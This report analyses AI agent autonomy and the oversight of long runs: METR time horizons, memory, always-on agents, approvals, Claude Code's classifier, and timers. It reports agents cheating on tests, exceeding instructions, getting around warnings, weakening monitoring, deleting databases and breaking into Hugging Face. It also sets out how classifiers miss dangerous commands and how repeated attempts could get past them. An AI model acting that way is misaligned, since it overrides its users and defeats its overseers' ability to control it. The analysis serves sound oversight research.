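The scoring makes so much difference because only a few long tasks determine where the curve drops to 50%. Unless Sol fails them, the curve hardly drops within the range that METR can measure, and the estimate depends on extrapolation. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

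The table applies both versions of Ord's model to the 160-hour operation.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | Chance of success, constant failure rate | Chance of success, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 0.005% | 3% |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 21% | 32% |
| As success | 270 hours | 66% | 60% |

All six figures extrapolate far beyond what METR's tasks can support, so none is a forecast. But an assessor could reach almost any conclusion about this operation by choosing which row and column to use.

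Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know what honest work an agent can do. It makes less sense for a risk assessment, because an agent that was sabotaging its developer would be unlikely to follow the developer's rules. But a flaw in METR's test environment may not exist in a real operation, so counting every trick as a success probably overstates the danger. A careful assessor would report the results with cheating counted each way and check which tricks would work outside the test environment.

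### Memory between runs

These calculations assume that the agent has to complete the operation in one attempt. That was fair for an agent that kept no memory between runs, because an unfinished plan would disappear with its context. An agent with persistent memory can stop, fail or start again without losing the whole plan.

Suppose the agent with a time horizon of 11.3 hours divides the 160-hour operation into 16 parts of ten hours each and saves its progress after every part. Under the half-life model, each attempt at a part has about a 54% chance of success. The agent needs about 30 attempts on average to finish all 16 parts, less than twice the work of a perfect run. Without saved progress, it would need about 18,000 attempts at the whole operation.

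The example favors the agent by assuming that it can tell when a part has failed, that a failure doesn't spoil earlier work, and that the operation divides neatly into parts. Many long tasks don't divide that way. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Memory can supply that knowledge, so it should help with these tasks too, though probably less than the example suggests.

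Forgetting was an incidental limit, and developers have been removing it because users want longer projects to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes the company's first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction, over millions of tokens in one task. A later OpenAI white paper, *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, recommends durable threads, shared memory and recurring work so that a project can continue beyond a single prompt.

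Even an agent without a memory feature may be able to leave notes for a later run. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents handed over their work through files on a shared server. An assessor who assumes that an agent forgets therefore needs to check every place the agent can write to and a later run could read.

### Always-on agents

Some agents now work with no expected end. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes agents that OpenAI released to some paying subscribers in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and carries its context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. When nobody has given it a task, it looks for ways to help. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, three weeks earlier and made most uses of it free.

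Gizmodo's *Nevertheless OpenAI persists with new always on agent* reports on code for a similar feature in Codex that seems to let the agent create its own follow-up tasks. Users had seen the agent's limit as a defect, complaining that Codex sometimes shut off before finishing its work.

Running all the time doesn't by itself extend an agent's time horizon. An agent that sorts email for a year does thousands of short tasks but may still be unable to carry out one long plan. But if it also remembers what it has done, it can retry a failed step any number of times. The number of steps, *n* in the simple model, also keeps growing without anyone deciding to start another run.

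OpenAI restricts these agents in ways that don't depend on endurance. While an agent is working on its own initiative, it has read-only access to the user's apps, so it can't send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must pass a separate check. The read-only rule limits the immediate damage from self-started work, but the agent may remember what it has read when a later task allows it to act.

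These agents run on GPT-6 Astra, the model whose autonomy helped trigger OpenAI's internal safeguards before its release. An assessment that assumes short runs and no memory would not describe the product that subscribers use.

### Was unreliability ever a barrier?

A critic could reply that persistent memory removed very little protection, because agents' unreliability was never a dependable barrier. If an agent has a 3% chance of completing an operation and makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A company that runs thousands of agents could make that many attempts without noticing.

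The attempts may not be independent, since the agent may fail at the same point every time. GPT-5's results suggest this is common. In that case, the average success rate is still a poor guide, because the operation could just as easily be one the agent nearly always completes.

Unreliability protects people only from harm that requires a long sequence of successes. An unreliable agent can also do harm by failing. Mistakes led agents to delete the PocketOS and Replit databases, and a failed attempt at sabotage could damage a system as badly as a successful one.

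The critic is right that unreliability doesn't guarantee safety, but goes too far in dismissing it entirely. In AISI's hacking tests, older models lost track of the task long before they used up their token budgets. Weak endurance probably ruled out some long operations for a time. It also gave developers time to prepare. In its February system card, OpenAI promised faster work on safeguards for internal use, but five months later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

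### What a risk assessment needs instead

An assessment that relies on an agent's inability to complete long operations needs a date after which it no longer applies. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, though it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. If an operation is eight times too long for an agent, the gap would close in about 11 months at tenfold annual growth, or about 23 months at threefold. An assessor should state the size of the gap and repeat the tests well before it could close. METR designed its exercise to allow for such repetition by assessing companies periodically instead of waiting for each new model.

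The tests also have to cover the system that people use. The assessor has to give the agent its memory, its best harness and the largest budget available inside the company, and resume the run when the agent gives up. If the agent works with other agents, the assessor should test the group.

Once agents can sustain a long operation, the safety argument has to rest on their motives and opportunities. METR's evidence about motives, which came from how agents behaved when they had a chance to overreach, was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely exceeded their instructions in order to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

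Opportunity is easier for a developer to control. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. These measures can fail, but a longer time horizon doesn't automatically make them ineffective.

If there is no good test for an ability, the developer should assume that the model has it. OpenAI followed this rule for hacking in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI was even less able to measure long-range autonomy, yet it treated the lack of evidence there as a reason to leave the safeguards out.

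## Approvals, timers and other stopping points in long agent runs

Once an agent can work through the night, its own limits no longer determine when a person reviews its work. Someone has to choose when that happens, by setting a deadline, requiring approvals or training the agent to ask. Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, the company replaced user approval of each command with an automatic check as the default on most of its subscription plans.

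### How Claude Code's runs end

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting Claude with larger jobs.

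People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the interruptions prevented harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Nobody could have interrupted the single command that deleted PocketOS's database.

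Claude also stops by itself. On complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Crane's agent needed to ask for credentials or access when it found that its credentials didn't match. The percentages rely on Claude's own classification of the stops, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

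People seem to supervise agents less on tasks where runs are likely to be longer. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### The supervisor tires before the agent

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone who carefully checked 100 commands and rejected the three bad ones would have the same approval rate, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The more important measure is how often they reject dangerous commands.

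To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. The company also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that carries out the automatic check. The published totals give this breakdown:

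| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, because the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Unless the vendor randomized the timing of the dangerous commands, part of the decline may have another cause, because the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

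However, tiredness can't be the main problem, since even the fresh testers missed 83%. The opportunity-cost theory of fatigue offers an explanation. Almost every check finds nothing, so the next one seems worth little, and the developer has other work to do. On this theory, the developer's attention moves elsewhere long before they are exhausted.

The study may exaggerate how badly developers perform in practice, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

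Longer and more numerous runs make the supervisor's job harder, and can wear the supervisor out even though the agent never tires. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who often runs three or four sessions at once. If each of four sessions requested permission every two minutes, he would get 50 requests in 25 minutes.

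Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

Users might pay more attention if agents asked for approval less often and about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read them. But many of these rejections are probably about the software's design rather than its safety. A plan also can't cover what the agent improvises later. Crane might well have approved a plan to repair the staging environment, which would not have mentioned deleting a production volume.

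### A reviewer that doesn't get bored

In automatic review, a second model, called the classifier, handles the approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. The classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before the harness carries them out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad command, or the pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

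The review has two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about the same material at more length and can reverse the decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions: ordinary commands by its own staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and simulated attempts to leak data.

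| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 1,000 harmless actions, the filter alone would interrupt the agent 85 times and the full system four times, but the full system lets more dangerous actions through. Its 17% miss rate comes from about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

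In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. One of the system's rules is meant to stop an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, which is very close to the PocketOS case.

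Results from outside the company vary with the difficulty of the test. The safety lab Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in 128 ambiguous scenarios, where many of the risky changes were file edits that bypass the classifier. These results are compatible with the tester study's 89% success rate because that study used clearly dangerous commands. In the accidents described earlier, it was often unclear what the user had allowed.

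Among real-world sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose the mode themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he goes back to checking every action by hand when he works on production systems. If others do the same, the manual sessions include more work where mistakes are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

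The benefit also depends on how much more work people give the agent. In the simple model of cumulative risk, the expected number of dangerous actions that get through equals the number of steps times the risk per step times the share the reviewer misses. At the rates in the tester study, automatic review lowers that share from 86.4% to 11%. Adopters on business plans submitted 25% more code. If users give the agent that much more work, the expected number of dangerous actions that get through still falls by about 84%.

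Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. If the amount of work also grew ninefold, which doesn't necessarily follow, about 15% more dangerous actions would get through than before. In that case, better review would have allowed longer runs without making the user any safer.

In an earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments. It has since dropped that caution for most work but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

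### A limit on refusals

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if it is unattended.

This rule restores some of the protection that the tendency to give up used to provide. It limits how long the agent can keep trying to get past a prohibition, without limiting how many times it can fail at a hard problem. A step budget would limit both.

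The protection is only partial. Suppose an agent tries three versions of the same dangerous command, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, at least one version gets through about 43% of the time. If the classifier gives the same result every time, the figure stays at 17%. The real figure is probably in between, since a classifier that is wrong about the user's consent once is likely to be wrong again.

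In very long runs, the rule can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If 0.4% of harmless actions are refused, an agent will average 20 refusals in 5,000 actions. An unattended run would then end because of its length, which makes the rule a fatigue-like limit. Limiting the rate of refusals instead would avoid this, but an agent could then keep its rate low by mixing harmless actions with forbidden attempts.

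### OpenAI's shutdown timer

A deadline can stop an agent without anyone having to judge its individual actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a deadline for autonomous work. The agent and the user must share an understanding of the scope, meaning which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must ask. Every scope "must include a shutdown timer", after which the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope.

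OpenAI recommends writing the scope in a structured form, with fields for the latest permitted time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. In one example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the reservations, and asks for confirmation before it starts.

The section also covers some ways around a limit, such as starting subagents. An agent may not start them without explicit authorisation, and any it does start must work under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. Before an irreversible step, the agent should prepare for a possible shutdown midway, for example by making a backup or recording how to undo what it has done. This reduces the damage if a deadline falls in the middle of a job. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because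 this could teach them to confirm everything.

The requirement has the document's highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. It dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list no changes to it in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates.

The text doesn't specify the timer's length, so a one-year deadline would satisfy its wording. This matters for OpenAI's always-on agents. Each task they start could have its own timer, or the user could have to renew the whole arrangement every week. Weekly renewal would do more to catch an agent whose owner has forgotten about it.

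A written rule also depends on the model obeying it, and OpenAI's models have broken other rules during long runs. If the deadline exists only in the conversation, compaction may remove it. A timer in the harness would avoid both problems, as long as the agent can't change it. That may be hard to guarantee, since some of OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's monitoring.

### Agents that expire like internet packets

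The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain had proposed a more general limit a year earlier, in a podcast interview (*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He worried about agents that people start and then forget. Someone might pay $500 for an agent to harass an enemy wherever that enemy appears online, and the harassment could continue long after the customer lost interest. Regular subscription payments provide a natural checkpoint, but a person can pay for years of computing in advance.

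Zittrain's model is the "time to live" of internet packets, the small units in which data travels. Routers forward packets to each other, and a mistake in their settings can send a packet in a loop. Each packet therefore carries a limit on how many times routers may forward it. When the count runs out, the router that has the packet discards it, so lost packets don't clog the network.

Zittrain proposes giving each agent a set number of steps, after which it should "chill out until it is reanimated through human intervention". Different kinds of agent could have different limits. A label would show the limit to others, so a website could be wary of an agent allowed a million steps. Agents would also carry a kind of licence plate that identifies them and offers a way to reach whoever is responsible for them. The law could encourage labelling by capping people's liability for harm caused by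 their labelled agents.

The comparison with packets has weaknesses. Discarding a packet does little harm because the sender can send another, whereas stopping an agent may leave a database half changed. Routers also enforce the limit on packets, which have no way to influence the routers. For agents, the model's provider could do the counting, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer could leave the counter out. A limit on each agent wouldn't have stopped PHASEONE10841 from handing its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, unless the newcomer had inherited the first agent's count.

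The proposal works best against neglect, which is what Zittrain had in mind. If Amazon's failed coding project had needed a person to renew it every week, the loss could have been about $84,000 instead of $1.8 million. This assumes the person would have looked at the results before clicking "renew", and the approval rates in Claude Code are a reason to doubt that. Still, someone who renews a project weekly has far fewer decisions to make than someone who gets a request every two minutes.

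### What each kind of stop catches

Timers, approvals and the agent's own judgement fail in different circumstances, so one can cover for another.

| Kind of stop | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| External timer | Forgotten runs and slow loops | Work cut off halfway | The harm comes before the deadline, or someone renews the run without looking |
| Human approval | Actions that an attentive person would recognise as wrong | Time spent waiting for an answer | The person approves by habit |
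| The agent's judgement | Unclear instructions and missing access | Idle time when it asks needlessly | The agent doesn't notice the problem, or carries on regardless |

Agents lose much more time waiting for approval at night, when supervisors are away. Vorwerck reports that an agent at Nuro worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had asked for permission at 10:20 p.m. and its supervisor had returned at 9 a.m., it would have completed only 20 minutes of work. In Prime Intellect's contest, Claude Code lost about 22 hours to waiting because it kept asking for direction.

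A timer that allows a whole night's work is less disruptive than that, but it would go off too late to stop anything fast, such as the accounting agent's loop or the PocketOS deletion. There is also little direct evidence that timers have prevented harm. The mass stop during the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't count as an example, because the cause of the stop is unknown.

Unlike approvals and timers, the agent's own judgement can stop a run at the right moment without anyone watching. GPT-6 Astra's results are the best evidence that training improves this judgement, but the model tried to get around a warning or denied access in almost a fifth of test runs, so it still needs another check. Claude's frequent questions are weaker evidence, because an agent that asks which design the user prefers may not ask before deleting a database.

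Human approval seems most useful when only a few important actions require it. Before automatic review was available, the Nuro engineer built a small program that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He still checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has set automatic review not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from customers in Anthropic's own marketing and don't include measurements of the harm prevented. But the approach addresses the cause of the problem, because someone who sees five requests a day has more reason to read each one than someone who sees 500.

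### What the law could require

Legislators might try to keep people in control of agents by requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such rules add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but its tester study, in which human approval missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, supports the argument.

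Limiting how long a person may supervise agents, as transport regulators limit driving hours, would at best keep supervisors performing as well as the fresh testers, who caught only about 17%.

Anthropic would prefer rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. This is a better aim but harder to verify, because a company can produce a log of approvals much more easily than proof that anyone was paying attention. The tester study suggests a way to check. A regulator could require companies to occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous command into real work and report how often a person or an automated check stopped it.
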